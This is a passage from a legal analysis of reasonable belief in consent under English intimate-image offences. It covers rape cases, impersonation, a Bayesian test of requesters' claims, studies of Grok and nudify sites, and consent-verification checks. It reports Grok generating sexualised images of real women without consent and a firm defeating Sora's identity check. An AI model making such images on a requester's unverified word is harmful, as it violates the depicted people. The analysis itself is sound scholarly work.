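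Seventeen of the men appealed, but only Husamettin Dogan went through with it, according to *Appeal Trial Opens in Gisèle Pelicot Rape Case*. He told the appeal court in Nîmes in October 2025 that Dominique Pelicot had lured him to the house and that he had felt trapped. DW reports that Gisèle Pelicot asked him to his face when she had given him her consent, then answered "Never" herself. This time a jury sat with the judges. The court convicted him again and raised his sentence from nine years to ten.

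France changed its definition of rape the following month. The law now refers to any non-consensual sexual act and requires consent to be free, informed, specific, prior and revocable. The reform makes the woman's own agreement the central issue, which leaves less room for a claim of delegated consent. It kept the requirement of intent rather than adopting a test of reasonable belief, so a French court could in principle still acquit a man who made an honest but unreasonable mistake about consent.

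### Messages forged in the victim's name

The defendants in all of these cases knew they were hearing from a husband, but in Casper, Wyoming, in 2009, Ty McDowell thought he was hearing from the woman herself. Her former boyfriend, Jebidiah Stipe, had posted an advertisement on Craigslist, pretending to be her and asking for a man to carry out a "rape fantasy". McDowell answered it, went to her home and raped her.

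Both men pleaded guilty, so there was no trial to test whether the forged messages gave McDowell a defence. Each received 60 years, UPI (2013) reports. McDowell later tried to reopen his case, but only on the ground that the judge had not properly told him about his right to appeal, and the Wyoming Supreme Court rejected his petition, according to KOWB 1290's *Wyoming Supreme Court Rejects Internet Assault Appeal*. No court has therefore decided, on these facts, whether a person deceived by an impersonator is excused.

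The Washington Times (2014) describes a similar fraud by Justin Crawford, of Twin Falls, Idaho, who posed online as a woman who wanted someone to rape her in her home. Two men broke in, and the woman fought both of them off. Crawford pleaded guilty to soliciting rape.

Under the 2003 Act, McDowell would have had a better argument than Morgan's companions. He could have said that the woman herself had described what she wanted, without anyone else interpreting her wishes. The jury would have had to decide whether it was reasonable to believe that she had written the messages. An anonymous advertisement from a stranger is poor evidence of who wrote it, especially when the act requested would be a violent crime if the author were someone else. McDowell also saw her resist, even if the messages had led him to expect it.

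Confirming the source resolves more doubt about a message from the depicted person than about someone else's report of her consent. If the message is genuine, the recipient has her own words, and the main remaining question is whether they cover the picture. If a boyfriend reports that she agreed, confirming that he is her boyfriend does little to show that she did. He may be lying, may have misheard her, or may be treating her agreement to a swimsuit picture as agreement to a nude.

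Impersonation can therefore produce a reasonable mistake more easily than a report can. Suppose a woman has exchanged messages with a photographer friend for years from the same account. Her former partner gets into the account and, writing in her usual style and including details that probably only she would know, asks the friend to make a nude picture of her from an old portrait. The friend might well have a reasonable belief in her consent under section 66E, even though she knew nothing about the request. A stranger who uploads a woman's photograph to an image generator and writes "this is me" is also impersonating her, but no such history supports the claim.

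### When the police may rely on someone else's permission

American law on police searches offers a better precedent for relying on a third person's word. In *Illinois v Rodriguez* (1990), Gail Fischer told Chicago police that Edward Rodriguez had beaten her and was asleep in an apartment. She called it "our" apartment, said she had clothes and furniture there, and let the officers in with a key. They had no warrant, and they found cocaine inside. But Fischer had moved out weeks earlier and taken the key without Rodriguez's knowledge, so she had no right to let anyone in.

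The US Supreme Court ruled six to three that the entry was lawful if the officers had reasonably believed that Fischer had authority over the apartment. The majority reasoned that the Constitution forbids unreasonable searches, and that an officer can act reasonably and still get the facts wrong. The court sent the case back to Illinois to decide whether the officers' belief had been reasonable.

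This is about as helpful as a precedent could be for someone who relies on a requester's word. The man whose privacy was at stake was asleep inside, the officers did not wake him to ask, and the person who gave permission had no right to give it. Yet the court was willing to uphold the search. If a reasonable mistake about a third person's authority can justify entering a man's home, it might seem odd to punish someone for a similar mistake about a picture.

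One answer is that authority over a shared home differs from authority over another person's body. In an earlier case, *United States v Matlock* (1974), the Supreme Court explained why one occupant can let the police into a shared home. People who live together each have a right to use the place, so each can admit visitors, and each takes the risk that the other will. No such arrangement exists for a person's body. A woman who moves in with her boyfriend accepts that he may let a plumber into the bathroom while she is out, but not that he may let the plumber touch her.

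The Supreme Court has also limited which mistakes it will excuse. In *Stoner v California* (1964), police searched a hotel guest's room with the desk clerk's permission. The court held the search unlawful because a clerk cannot waive a guest's rights, even if the police think he can. *Rodriguez* left that ruling in place. The officers in *Rodriguez* could rely on a mistaken belief that Fischer lived in the apartment, which would have given her authority if true. The officers in *Stoner* knew they were dealing with a clerk and were wrong about what clerks may permit.

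Delegated consent fails for the same reason as the clerk's permission. Someone who thinks a boyfriend can agree to a nude picture on his girlfriend's behalf has misunderstood the law, and he would still have committed an offence if every fact he believed were true. Reported consent is closer to *Rodriguez* because the maker's mistake is about a fact. If the girlfriend really had told her boyfriend that she agreed to this picture, the maker would have committed no offence.

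Consent to the use of a likeness is also easier to delegate than consent to physical intimacy. Actors and models routinely let agents license their images, and a film contract may provide for a digital nude double. Suppose a producer tells a visual-effects artist that the lead actress's contract allows one. The artist has only the producer's word, but the production would normally need her signature, and the producer would face serious trouble for lying. A court might well find the artist's belief reasonable. The producer's word carries weight because a signed contract should support it, whereas nothing comparable supports a boyfriend's claim to speak for his girlfriend.

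Even then, a bare assertion is not enough under *Rodriguez*. Fischer had a key, injuries that supported her account, and a detailed story about her belongings. The majority added that officers cannot always take an invitation at face value, even from someone who says she lives there, because the circumstances might lead a reasonable person to doubt her and inquire further.

Justice Marshall, writing for the three dissenters, thought the decision too generous because the officers could have gone to a judge for a warrant. He believed Rodriguez had not given up any of his privacy to Fischer, and that a reasonable mistake by the police could not change that. His point about the warrant is stronger for synthetic images. The police had some reason to hurry, with an injured woman and a suspect to arrest, but it is hard to think of a nude picture that someone has to make before the depicted person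 has time to reply to a message.

The difference in stakes, however, favours the defendant. The issue in *Rodriguez* was whether a court could use the cocaine as evidence, not whether to punish the officers. Lawmakers usually require more fault to punish someone than to exclude evidence, so a court that forgives reasonable mistakes by the police has at least as much reason to forgive them in a criminal defendant. Section 66E already excuses such mistakes. *Rodriguez* adds little to the argument over which beliefs are reasonable, beyond showing that another person's word can sometimes support one.

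### Does it matter that the maker never meets the depicted person?

The men in the rape cases were in the room with the victim, and most of them had clear signs that the husband's story was false. Mrs Morgan screamed, Leak's wife sobbed, and Gisèle Pelicot lay unconscious. The courts may have rejected these men's beliefs because of what they saw and heard, without deciding that trusting a husband is unreasonable. Somebody who makes a picture from a photograph on a screen sees no distress and doesn't talk to the woman, so she has no chance to object. He could argue that the rape cases don't count against him, because nothing contradicted what he had been told.

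Two of the Winchester convictions weaken this argument. Prosecutors said that when Macksoni visited in February 2017, Joanne Young thought she was having sex with her husband and did not know anyone else was there. If so, she may have given Macksoni no sign of refusal, and might even have seemed willing. The jury still convicted him of rape. There was no recording of Hassan's visit in February 2023, and the evidence that placed him at the house came from messages and data on his phone. Neither case is a clear test of the argument, because Hassan's victim was drugged, blindfolded and restrained, and the jury may have disbelieved both men. But the verdicts show that a husband's word can fail as a defence even when there is no footage of the woman saying no.

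The lack of an encounter does make it easier for a defendant to claim an honest mistake. The Advisory Group on the Law of Rape thought that mistaken belief would seldom succeed because a man accused of rape nearly always says first that the woman did consent. Once jurors reject that, he looks like a liar, and they are unlikely to believe that he made an honest mistake. The maker of an image can avoid this problem by admitting that he never spoke to the depicted person, doesn't know what she wanted, and relied on what her boyfriend told him. That account is consistent, and the prosecution may find it hard to prove that he didn't believe the boyfriend.

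His belief must also have been reasonable, which is harder to show when he has had no contact with the woman. A man who is with a woman may have her words, expression and conduct to go on, and even if he misreads them, he can at least point to them as the basis for his belief. The maker of an image has nothing from her. He can't infer consent from her silence if she doesn't know there is anything to object to, and his belief can be no better founded than the word of the person who asked for the picture.

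The Advisory Group's reasons for defending *Morgan* are also much weaker for images. It opposed a reasonableness test for rape partly because sexual relationships involve different degrees of persuasion and encouragement, so jurors would struggle to say how a reasonable man would behave. Driving, by contrast, has settled standards of care. The group also thought it unjust to convict a merely careless man of a crime that carried life imprisonment. Making a picture at a computer involves little of the ambiguity of sexual relationships, because the maker either has some indication of consent from the depicted person or has none. The maximum penalty under section 66E is also much lower, currently six months.

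The maker also has more time than the men in the rape cases had. He can ask the boyfriend for the woman's number and wait a week for her answer before making the picture. Section 66G directs the court to consider any steps he took to find out whether she consented, and it makes no exception for people who were unable to ask. A maker who could not reach her may have a good reason for not asking, but that does not explain why he thought she agreed, and he could have declined to make the picture.

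## How much is a requester's assertion worth as evidence, and which checks would add to it?

When a requester writes "she agreed", he may mean only that she agreed to the original photograph, which is not enough under section 66E. He may instead mean that she let him try an AI tool on it, approved this particular picture, or said that other people could see it.

Even agreement to "a nude version" can be unclear. The depicted person can only agree to a description, because the picture doesn't exist yet. She may have imagined something like a life drawing, but the result may be a sexual scene because the requester typed something else or the system filled in details he left out. She may have assumed that he would use his own computer, not upload her photograph to a company that keeps a copy. He may also be relying on something she said before they broke up.

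### Two lawsuits over what a model agreed to

In June 2026 Molly Tranchin, a Dallas influencer, sued the underwear company EBY in a federal court in California. She had agreed to promote EBY's products under a paid contract, according to Casady (2026), in *Dallas Influencer Sues Over Apparel Company's Deepfake, Partially Nude Instagram Post*. The Fashion Law's *What Happens When a Brand Uses AI to "Alter" Influencer Content?* (2026) explains that the company could also publish posts directly through her Instagram account.

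Tranchin alleges that she gave EBY a tasteful video in October 2025, and that EBY posted a version altered with AI so that her breasts appeared to show through a sheer bra. The contract allegedly allowed one round of reasonable edits, according to Hoodline's *Dallas Influencer Says Lingerie Brand's AI Edit Left Her Exposed* (2026), an AI-assisted article that relays Bloomberg Law's account of the complaint. EBY did not immediately respond to reporters.

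Suppose that an employee of another company with a similar contract uploads a model's video to an image generator, asks it to make her partly nude, and types "she's under contract and has agreed to edits". Both statements are true, so better lie detection would not show whether she consented. That depends on whether the edit is "reasonable" under the contract, and the AI system sees only the employee's message, which leaves out that word.

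A fashion model, Francheska Pujols, has brought a similar claim against the retailer Rainbow USA in New York. She had licensed photographs of herself and allowed certain changes to them. She alleges that Rainbow used AI to show her in poses, clothes and settings she had never been photographed in, and that at least one image exposed undergarments she had never modelled. The law firm Loeb & Loeb notes in *When Does an AI Alteration Become a New Depiction?* (2026) that licences often let a company "edit" or "modify" pictures but rarely anticipate software that can invent new ones. Even a signed contract, which is much better evidence than a boyfriend's word, can therefore leave the scope of consent in dispute.

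### How far a bare assertion shifts the odds

Here we set scope aside and assume that "she agreed" always means agreement to the picture requested. The statement's value as evidence then depends on how common consent is among such requests, how often requesters who have consent mention it, and how often those without it falsely claim it. Nobody has reliable figures for any of these, so the numbers below are assumptions chosen only to show how the calculation works.

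Imagine 1,000 requests for intimate images of real adults. In 100 of them, or 10%, the depicted person has consented, and 90 of those requesters say so. Of the 900 requesters without consent, 60%, or 540, also claim to have it. An operator therefore receives 630 claims of consent, of which 90 are true. Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for updating a probability on new evidence, gives the same result:

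P(consent | assertion) = (0.9 × 0.1) / (0.9 × 0.1 + 0.6 × 0.9) ≈ 0.14

The assertion raises the probability of consent only from 10% to about 14%, because requesters with consent are just 1.5 times as likely to claim it as requesters without it. This figure is called the *likelihood ratio*. A statement that honest people nearly always make is still weak evidence if dishonest people often make it too.

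A requester's assertion of consent becomes worthless as evidence if making it is enough to get the image. A requester whose first attempt fails can add "she's fine with it" and try again, and he can tell other people that this works. Once all 1,000 requesters say it, 100 of them are telling the truth, so the probability of consent is back at 10%.

Now suppose the operator adds a check that 90% of consenting cases pass and only 2% of non-consenting cases pass. It lets through 90 requests with consent and 18 without, so about 83% of the requests that pass (90 of 108) have consent. The likelihood ratio is 45. The check also turns away 10 requesters who had consent.

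The results depend heavily on the starting assumption:

| Assumed share of requests with consent | After an assertion made by 90% and 60% | If everyone asserts consent | After a check passed by 90% and 2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.5% | 1% | 31% |
| 10% | 14% | 10% | 83% |
| 50% | 60% | 50% | 98% |

An operator whose customers are mostly couples might start near the bottom of the table, and a website that advertises that it can undress anyone might start near the top. The 2% figure matters as much. If requesters learned to beat the check and 20% of those without consent passed, the probability in the 10% case would fall from 83% to 33%. Even at the original rates, a service that received a million such requests would make 18,000 images without consent.

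Section 66G does not set a percentage, and magistrates will not calculate one to decide whether a belief was reasonable. A friend who has known a couple for years has evidence that this example leaves out, but a stranger's unverified assertion comes with no such history. An operator that receives thousands of these assertions has little evidence beyond the general pattern.

### What researchers know about real requests

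People usually ask for intimate images in private. Around the end of 2025, however, many did so publicly on the social network X, replying to other people's posts and asking Grok, the site's chatbot, to alter the pictures. This gave researchers an unusual chance to study the requests.

*Grok Unleashed* (Bouchaud, 2026), written for the European non-profit AI Forensics, covers 50,000 posts that mentioned Grok between 25 December and 1 January, along with 20,000 images that Grok had generated for about 8,500 users. Bouchaud did not filter either sample by content. An AI model classified the images, and a manual check of 100 confirmed the proportions for clothing and gender. In 53% of the images, someone wore minimal clothing, such as underwear or a bikini, and 81% of those people appeared to be women. Only 6% of the images showed a public figure whom the model recognised. Common words in the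 image requests included "her", "remove" and "bikini".

About 95% of the posts mentioning Grok were replies, and in 97.5% of those, the person replying was not the author of the original post. These percentages cover all mentions of Grok, including ordinary questions, so they don't show how many people were altering a stranger's picture. Bouchaud estimated only that at least a quarter of the mentions asked for an image. AI Forensics' follow-up brief, *AI-generated Image Abuse* (2026), however, describes all 50,000 posts as requests for images. It also states that users sexualised women's photographs without the women's consent. The wording of many requests makes that very plausible, but nobody asked the women whether they had consented, and the researchers did not count how many requesters claimed to have permission.

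A bikini picture also may not legally be an intimate image, so the 53% is not a count of potential offences. The share of pictures showing people in minimal clothing fell below 10% by 13 and 14 January, after X had begun to restrict the feature. The New York Times (2026) used AI models to analyse 525,000 images that Grok posted in the first week of January. It noted that Grok's separate app and website still let people make sexual content in private. Any couples who made such pictures together would probably have done so there, and a study of public replies would have missed them.

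Cui, Wu and Zhang (2026), in *From Celebrities to Anyone*, collected 80,366 posts over 41 days from the *Adult Requests* section of 4chan, an anonymous message board where users post a photograph and ask strangers to turn it into sexual content. They identified 24,105 synthetic sexual images and videos, about 56% of which showed people who were not celebrities. A typical request consisted of an ordinary photograph and a short instruction such as "undress". One person offering to make videos posted rules telling users to submit one picture, pick one of three sexual scenes and wait their turn. The rules did not mention the consent of the person in the picture.

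The shift away from celebrities makes a requester's word harder to assess. An operator has good reason to doubt a claim that a famous singer agreed to a nude picture, but has nothing to compare the claim with when it concerns an unknown woman whom the requester calls his girlfriend. Cui and colleagues treat all of this material as non-consensual by definition, which is probably close to the truth on that 4chan board, but their figures therefore don't measure how often consent was present. People who have a partner's agreement also have little reason to ask strangers there, so the board provides little evidence about the customers of a mainstream image generator.

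Some requesters have a motive to lie. *Mapping the 'Nudify' Tools Ecosystem* (2026), a study by ISD, a think tank that researches online harm, found that many requests seemed to be about control and power as well as sexual gratification, and that requesters often aimed to humiliate the target in public. Someone with that aim is likely to lie about the target's consent if doing so would get them the image.

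Websites built for undressing people in photographs seldom ask for more than the user's word. Gibson, Olszewski and colleagues (2025), in *Analyzing the AI Nudification Application Ecosystem*, examined 20 of them in July 2024. Ten said in their terms of service, which many users never open, that users must have the subject's consent. Seven of those ten also told users this when checking their age or before making an image. The other ten did not state the requirement. Two sites invited customers to undress "your girl", "your woman" or "your girlfriend", presenting a relationship as though it were permission. The researchers chose not to upload anyone's photograph, so they could not see whether a site ever refused a user who had declared consent.

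None of these studies measures the true rate of consent. To do that, researchers would have to identify the people in a representative sample of images and ask them privately whether they had agreed. Many of them would learn only then that the images existed. The assumed 10% could be far too high for an undressing website and too low for a service that couples use.

### Do higher stakes call for more evidence?

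If a friend told you that your neighbour was happy to lend you her ladder, you would probably just take it. If the same friend told you that your neighbour was happy for you to make a nude picture of her, you would want to hear it from the neighbour herself, even though your friend is as honest as before. Philosophers disagree about why.

According to a view called *moral encroachment*, a belief needs more evidence to be justified when a mistake could harm someone, so you can reasonably believe your friend about the ladder but not about the picture. Opponents say that the evidence supports both beliefs equally, and that the stakes affect only how you may act on them.

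In *Moral Risk and Communicating Consent* (2019), Renée Jorgensen Bolinger argues that consent lets people do valuable things together that would otherwise be too morally risky, but only if they can tell when they have it. Bolinger concludes that communicating consent is enough to give it, but that this places strict limits on what others may treat as communication. The argument supports relying on a clear yes from the person concerned. It gives much less support for relying on her boyfriend's word alone, since she has communicated nothing to the listener and may not know that anyone is asking.

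In *Don't Know, Don't Kill* (2007), an article about killing animals whose moral status is uncertain, Alexander Guerrero argues that how thoroughly a person must investigate a claim depends on what they would use the belief to justify. He later wrote about consent itself in *The Epistemology of Consent* (2021). Under the 2007 principle, you could rely on a requester's word to add a party hat to an image of his girlfriend, but you would be expected to ask her before undressing her in one. Section 66G's reference to steps taken to find out fits that principle.

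In *Evidentialism and Moral Encroachment* (2018), Georgi Gardiner rejects moral encroachment, the view that moral considerations can change how much evidence a justified belief requires. Gardiner discusses stereotyped beliefs, such as the assumption that a woman at a firm is probably an administrative assistant because most of the women there are. Such a belief can be morally objectionable, but Gardiner argues that we can explain why without appealing to moral encroachment.

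Moral encroachment has an odd consequence. If a man tells his brother and an image maker that his girlfriend agreed, the brother may be justified in believing it while the maker is not, because only the maker would act on it. Supporters can reply that we already treat belief this way, since a waiter's "I don't think there are nuts in it" satisfies most diners but not one with a severe allergy. Opponents would answer that the allergic diner may well believe the waiter and still be foolish to eat the dish.

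The dispute makes no practical difference to a bare assertion, because if the probability of consent is 14%, the evidence does not support belief in consent on either view. Both sides can also agree that the requester's motive weakens his testimony, since he gets the picture only if someone believes him, whereas your friend gains nothing from the ladder.

The dispute over moral encroachment could matter after a fairly good check, such as the one that raised the probability to 83%. The test in section 66G is whether the *belief* was reasonable, not whether it was reasonable to go ahead. On Gardiner's view, a person might reasonably believe in consent at 83% and still act badly by making a nude picture with a one-in-six chance of violating someone. The offence would then excuse conduct most people would call reckless. Moral encroachment avoids that result because the seriousness of a mistake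 makes the belief itself unreasonable. Magistrates don't have to settle the philosophy, because "all the circumstances" is broad enough to include how serious a mistake would be.

### What different checks can prove

An adult's picture can look exactly the same whether or not she agreed to it, so evidence of consent has to come from outside the picture. By contrast, Ding and Suresh (2025) point out in *The Malicious Technical Ecosystem* that software for detecting sexual images of children can use databases of known illegal pictures, because a child's consent is legally irrelevant.

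| Check | What it can show | How it can fail | Cost in privacy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tick-box completed by the requester | The requester claimed to have consent | Anyone can tick it | Almost none |
| Signed release | The depicted person signed a document, if someone verifies the signature | Forgery, deception or wording that does not cover the image | Name and signature |
| Confirmation sent to the depicted person | Whoever controls the phone or account said yes | The requester controls it | Contact details and a link to the request |
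| Live face match | Someone who resembles the person in the photograph is at the camera | Fake video, or presence mistaken for agreement | Facial measurements |
| Recorded consent statement | Someone with that face or voice spoke the words | Synthetic recording, pressure or vague wording | A recording that connects the person to intimate images |
| Identity records | Name and age | Borrowed or forged documents, and no evidence about this image | Identity documents held alongside sexual material |
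| Withdrawal of consent | The depicted person no longer agrees | The person does not know about the image, or copies survive | Often an account or proof of identity |

In 2025 Consumer Reports, an American consumer organisation, tested six companies that make synthetic copies of people's voices. With four of them, ElevenLabs, Speechify, PlayHT and Lovo, its researchers could copy a voice from publicly available audio without any technical check that the speaker had agreed. Those companies relied on customers ticking a box to declare that they had a right to use the voice. Because every customer has to tick the box, it doesn't help the operator tell honest customers from dishonest ones. It does leave a record that could help to prove that a particular customer lied, and it may make an honest customer stop and think.

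A signed release is stronger evidence, provided that somebody confirms with the depicted person that she signed it. Without that check, it is just something else the requester has supplied. Even a real signature does not guarantee consent. In 2020 a California judge ruled in favour of 22 women who had sued the pornography company GirlsDoPorn. They had signed its paperwork, but the company had persuaded them to take part by assuring them that the videos would not appear online. Nobody could have learned this from the documents alone. A release for a synthetic image should therefore describe the picture and specify who may see it, in terms the signer can understand.

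Asking the depicted person directly is the best way to find out whether she consented, but the value of her answer depends heavily on who supplies her contact details, since a requester could give the number of his own second phone. The operator gets better evidence by contacting an account that she opened before the request and has used for some time. When a user asked Grok to alter a photograph from someone else's post, X knew which account had posted it and could have asked that person first. The person who posts a photograph isn't always the person in it, but asking them would have been more useful than asking the stranger who wanted it changed.

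A confirmation message also has drawbacks. It tells a woman that someone wants a nude picture of her, and the operator gets contact details that she never agreed to share. The message has to describe the image, since a yes to "Can Tom edit your photo?" wouldn't show that she agreed to a nude one. The operator also has to treat silence as a refusal, because someone who ignores an unfamiliar message hasn't consented.

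OpenAI tried a more demanding method for ordinary video in September 2025. Its Sora app had a feature called *cameo* that let users put a real person's likeness into AI-generated videos. To create a cameo, the person recorded a short video of themselves, reading out numbers and moving their head so that the app could check that a live person was there. They then chose who else could use it, from nobody to everyone on the app. They could also see and delete videos that other people made with it, and withdraw permission. Sora did not allow nude videos of real people, so cameo was never a system for verifying consent to intimate images.

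The feature still had problems with verifying identity and with the scope of consent. Reality Defender, a company that sells deepfake detection, reported getting past the identity check within 24 hours with footage of public figures. Users who opened their cameos to others had agreed to appear in videos they could not foresee, and within days OpenAI let them add written limits, for example against appearing in political commentary. In November 2025 a judge temporarily barred OpenAI from using the name "cameo" in a trademark lawsuit brought by Cameo, a company that sells celebrity video messages, and OpenAI renamed the feature "characters". In March 2026 OpenAI announced that it was closing Sora, but neither the renaming nor the closure settled whether the consent controls worked.

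A recorded statement can show the scope of consent better than a face match, because the person says what they are agreeing to. Microsoft requires one from anyone whose voice a customer wants to copy with its custom voice service. The speaker gives their name and says they know a particular company will use the recordings to create a synthetic version of their voice. Microsoft then compares the voice in the statement with the voice in the recordings. HeyGen, which makes talking avatars from footage of real people, asks the person in the footage for a consent video.

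These statements usually give broad permission to make a voice or an avatar. An equivalent for intimate images would need to be narrower, perhaps "I agree that Tom may make one topless picture of me from this photograph, for the two of us". It would also need to include something unpredictable, such as a code shown on the screen, so that a requester could not reuse an old recording. As synthetic video improves, a requester may be able to fake the recording. A real recording would be sensitive, since a leak could reveal that the woman had agreed to nude images even if the images stayed private.

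American law has long required pornography producers to inspect performers' identity documents and keep records, mainly to exclude children. Mastercard went further in 2021, when it required banks to make sure that adult websites taking its cards verify the identity and age of the people shown and have their documented consent. These systems were designed for people who had taken part in a filming session. A man who makes a synthetic nude of his girlfriend may be able to photograph her driving licence while she is asleep, and the photo would prove only that he had access to the licence.

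Storing documents also creates risks. In October 2025 the messaging company Discord disclosed that hackers who had attacked one of its suppliers might have obtained images of identity documents that about 70,000 users had submitted to prove their age. A similar breach at an intimate-image service could expose people's names together with their nude pictures. An operator can reduce this risk by deleting the documents and keeping only a record that the check succeeded, but it would then have less evidence to show a court if someone later disputed the consent.

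The option to withdraw consent protects people who change their minds, but it is poor evidence that they agreed in the first place. *New Study Examines Features and Policies for 29 AI 'Undressing' Apps* (Bernard, 2025) reports that almost half of the apps studied by Columbia University researcher Kaylee Williams offered some procedure for removing images. People who do not know that a picture exists will not ask for its removal, so a lack of complaints is almost no evidence of consent. Removing a picture from the operator's servers also does not delete any copy the requester has downloaded. Withdrawal works better when the operator notifies the depicted person of each new picture, as Sora's controls partly did.

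Combining checks adds less evidence if one person can defeat them all. A violent partner may have a woman's phone, know where she keeps her passport and be able to make her sit in front of the camera. She could then pass a message check, an identity check and a live face match without having freely consented. A private conversation with a trained person might reveal the pressure, but few customers would accept one for a single picture.

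An operator could rely less on other people's word by letting adults make intimate images only of themselves, from their own accounts and after a live face match. A woman who wanted to give her boyfriend such a picture would make it herself and send it to him. She would write the prompt and see the result before he did, and she could delete it if it wasn't what she had in mind.

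## Whose belief counts: the user's, the AI system's or the operator's?

Evidence of consent helps a defendant only if it supports the defendant's own belief, so a court has to know whose belief it is examining. Under section 66E, it is the belief of the person who created the image. A photographer who edits a portrait by hand is the creator, but if a user uploads a portrait, types "undress her, she's fine with it" and gets a nude picture back, the creator could be the user, the operator or both.

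Whose belief counts affects how much the user's unverified assertion matters. The user knows what happened between him and the woman, so a court judging his belief would look at that and could largely ignore what he told the operator. The operator knows only what he typed, so if the operator created the picture, the court would have to ask whether a company could reasonably believe she had consented based on that message.

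### Who creates the picture?

The Grok images of January 2026 drew lawyers' attention to the undefined word "creates". Mills & Reeve's *What does the law have to say about Grok* (2026), a law firm's article published that month, asked whether the users or Grok had created the pictures, and whether the person typing or the company that controls Grok would be guilty. The article left these questions open, and they were hypothetical because section 66E was not yet in force.

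On one reading, the user creates the picture and the AI system is his tool. He chooses the woman, supplies her photograph and decides that she should be naked. If he did the same with ordinary editing software, he would be the creator, not the software company. The word "intentionally" also fits him, since he wants an intimate picture of this particular woman. If he asks for a picture of her in a winter coat and the model returns her topless, then on this reading nobody has intentionally created an intimate image.

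Elon Musk, whose company xAI makes Grok, took a similar position on 3 January, saying that anyone using Grok to make illegal content would face the same consequences as if they had uploaded it. Fedorczyk quotes that statement in *Chatbot-driven sexual abuse* and agrees that the real perpetrators are humans, not machines. But Fedorczyk does not think this frees the company of responsibility, and argues that developers should build in safeguards that prevent such images from being made.

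On a second reading, the operator is the creator. The best textual support for this is section 66F, which treats requesting an image as a separate offence from creating one. Suppose a man sends a photograph to an artist in Leeds with the message "undress her, she's fine with it". He has requested the picture, and the artist has created it. If he sends the same message to a company that generates the picture with an AI model, it isn't obvious why he should become the creator, when he has typed only six words and the model has supplied the body, the pose and the lighting.

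Another, more practical argument for this reading is that an operator can stop its system from making such pictures for anyone, while prosecutors have to pursue users one at a time. People suing xAI have made related arguments. According to Howse (2026), the British MP Jess Asato says the company is liable because the design of the underlying model enabled it to generate sexualised images of her. Bloomberg Government's *Grok Maker xAI Faces Non-Consensual Sexual Deepfake Class Suit* describes an American class action in which the plaintiffs allege that xAI did not filter sexual and abusive material out of its training data, and that Grok could not have made the pictures if it had. These are civil claims, so they won't settle the meaning of a word in an English criminal statute.

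The difficulty with the second reading is intention. An operator intends to run a service that makes pictures, but it may have no intention about this woman. A prosecutor could reply that the operator set up its servers to carry out whatever instructions users gave, and that this instruction was to undress her. That argument would be strong against a website that advertises undressing, but weak against a general image service whose filter missed a request.

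The remaining possibility is that both create the picture. Nothing in section 66E limits a picture to one creator. Lewis Nedas, a firm of criminal lawyers, says in *Grok in the Dock* that responsibility may lie with the user, the platform and the developer together, but calls the question contested. Macfarlanes, another law firm, warns anyone who builds or deploys image-generation tools in *X marks the spot* that the new offences have considerably widened the "criminal liability net".

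If the user and the operator are both creators, the court judges each one's belief separately and may reach different verdicts. Suppose a woman's sister convincingly but wrongly tells the woman's boyfriend that she would like a nude picture of herself for her birthday and has agreed to him making it. He might be acquitted because he had reason to trust the sister. The operator might not be, because it had never heard of the sister and had only his word.

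American legislators have left the same question open. Ding, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian (2026), in *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole*, found that several US states criminalise creating AI-generated intimate images without clearly defining who in the supply chain counts as a creator. Their map of the technology places training datasets, models and the apps that people type into under "creation". That is sensible for studying the industry, but a criminal court could hardly adopt it, because it would make the people who compiled a dataset years ago creators of every image later produced with its help.

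A court would probably readily consider the user a creator, especially if he ran the model on his own computer. It is much less certain that the operator is one too.

### The separate offence of asking

The uncertainty is unlikely to protect the user from liability. Mills & Reeve point out that even if section 66E did not apply to the person prompting Grok, section 66F would. Under *Requesting the creation of purported intimate image of adult*, a person commits an offence if they intentionally request a purported intimate image of someone who does not consent to the request, and they do not reasonably believe that she consents. The maximum penalty is the same as for creating the image.

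A user who types "undress her" commits the offence when he asks, even if he gets a refusal, provided that the woman did not consent to the request and he had no reasonable belief that she did. The request can be in general or specific terms. A separate version of the offence covers asking for a particular detail, such as a tattoo or a sexual pose, in any picture that somebody makes. Accepting an offer can also count as a request, so someone who pays a website and presses its "undress" button can't avoid liability by saying that he never asked for anything.

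Here the woman must consent to the request itself and, if he directs it to a particular person, to his asking that person. Suppose she tells her boyfriend that he can ask her friend, a photographer, to make a topless picture of her. He uploads her photograph to an image website instead. She agreed that someone could make such a picture, but not that he could ask the company that runs the website for it. When he types "she's fine with it", he may be thinking of a real conversation that doesn't cover this request.

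Section 66F is awkward to apply to chatbots because a request must be directed to a particular "person or persons", or be available to one or more people. A public reply asking Grok to undress someone clearly meets this requirement, because other users can read it. A private prompt may reach no human, so the prosecution would have to argue that the user directed it to the operator, since a company is a person in law. That argument seems right, because a customer who orders shoes from a website is ordering from the shop even if no employee reads the order. Someone who types the same words into a model on his own laptop has probably asked nobody, but he is then the obvious creator under section 66E.

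A user who lies about consent has no defence under either section. If he knows that the person depicted said no, he does not believe that she consents. The court would ask what he believed, even if he had forged a release that convinced the operator's trained reviewer. The Court of Appeal likewise upheld Leak's conviction in 1975 even though it quashed that of Cogan, the man he had misled.

The user can't use the operator's response as evidence either. The system had no information about the woman except what he gave it, so its compliance was not new evidence of her wishes, though he might argue that it would have refused if anything had been wrong with his request.

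### Why the AI system is not a defendant

Most criminal offences apply to a "person", which according to the law firm SHMA includes both human beings and legal persons such as companies. An AI system is neither, so magistrates can't fine or imprison it. Even if someone could show that a model had reasonably believed the user, in some sense, that would not be a defence for anyone else.

Some scholars think the law should nevertheless take account of what AI systems do and "know". Gervais and Nay (2026), in *The Phantom Agent*, separate whether an AI system should have legal status from how to attribute its conduct. They propose factors for deciding when a court should treat that conduct as intentional for a particular legal purpose, and argue that this serves the practical purposes of legal personhood without making the system a person.

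O'Keefe et al. (2025), in *Law-Following AI*, go further and argue that the law should impose duties directly on AI agents, meaning systems that can carry out tasks on their own. They call such a system a *legal actor*, which has duties but not necessarily rights. They compare it to a knife that could tell when someone was about to use it for murder and could retract its blade. People don't blame an ordinary knife for a stabbing, but it would be reasonable to require this one to retract. They add that these duties should not relieve developers and users of responsibility.

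Many legal duties depend on a mental state, and O'Keefe et al. consider several ways of dealing with that:

- A court could infer a mental state from outward facts, as it does with people. One possible rule is that an AI system "knows" whatever information someone enters into it.
- It could read the *chain of thought*, the written reasoning that some models produce before they answer, though this may not accurately reflect how the model reached its answer.
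- It could use interpretability research, which tries to work out what is going on inside a model.
- Lawmakers could drop the mental element for AI systems, or ask what a reasonable person with the same information and abilities would have expected to happen.

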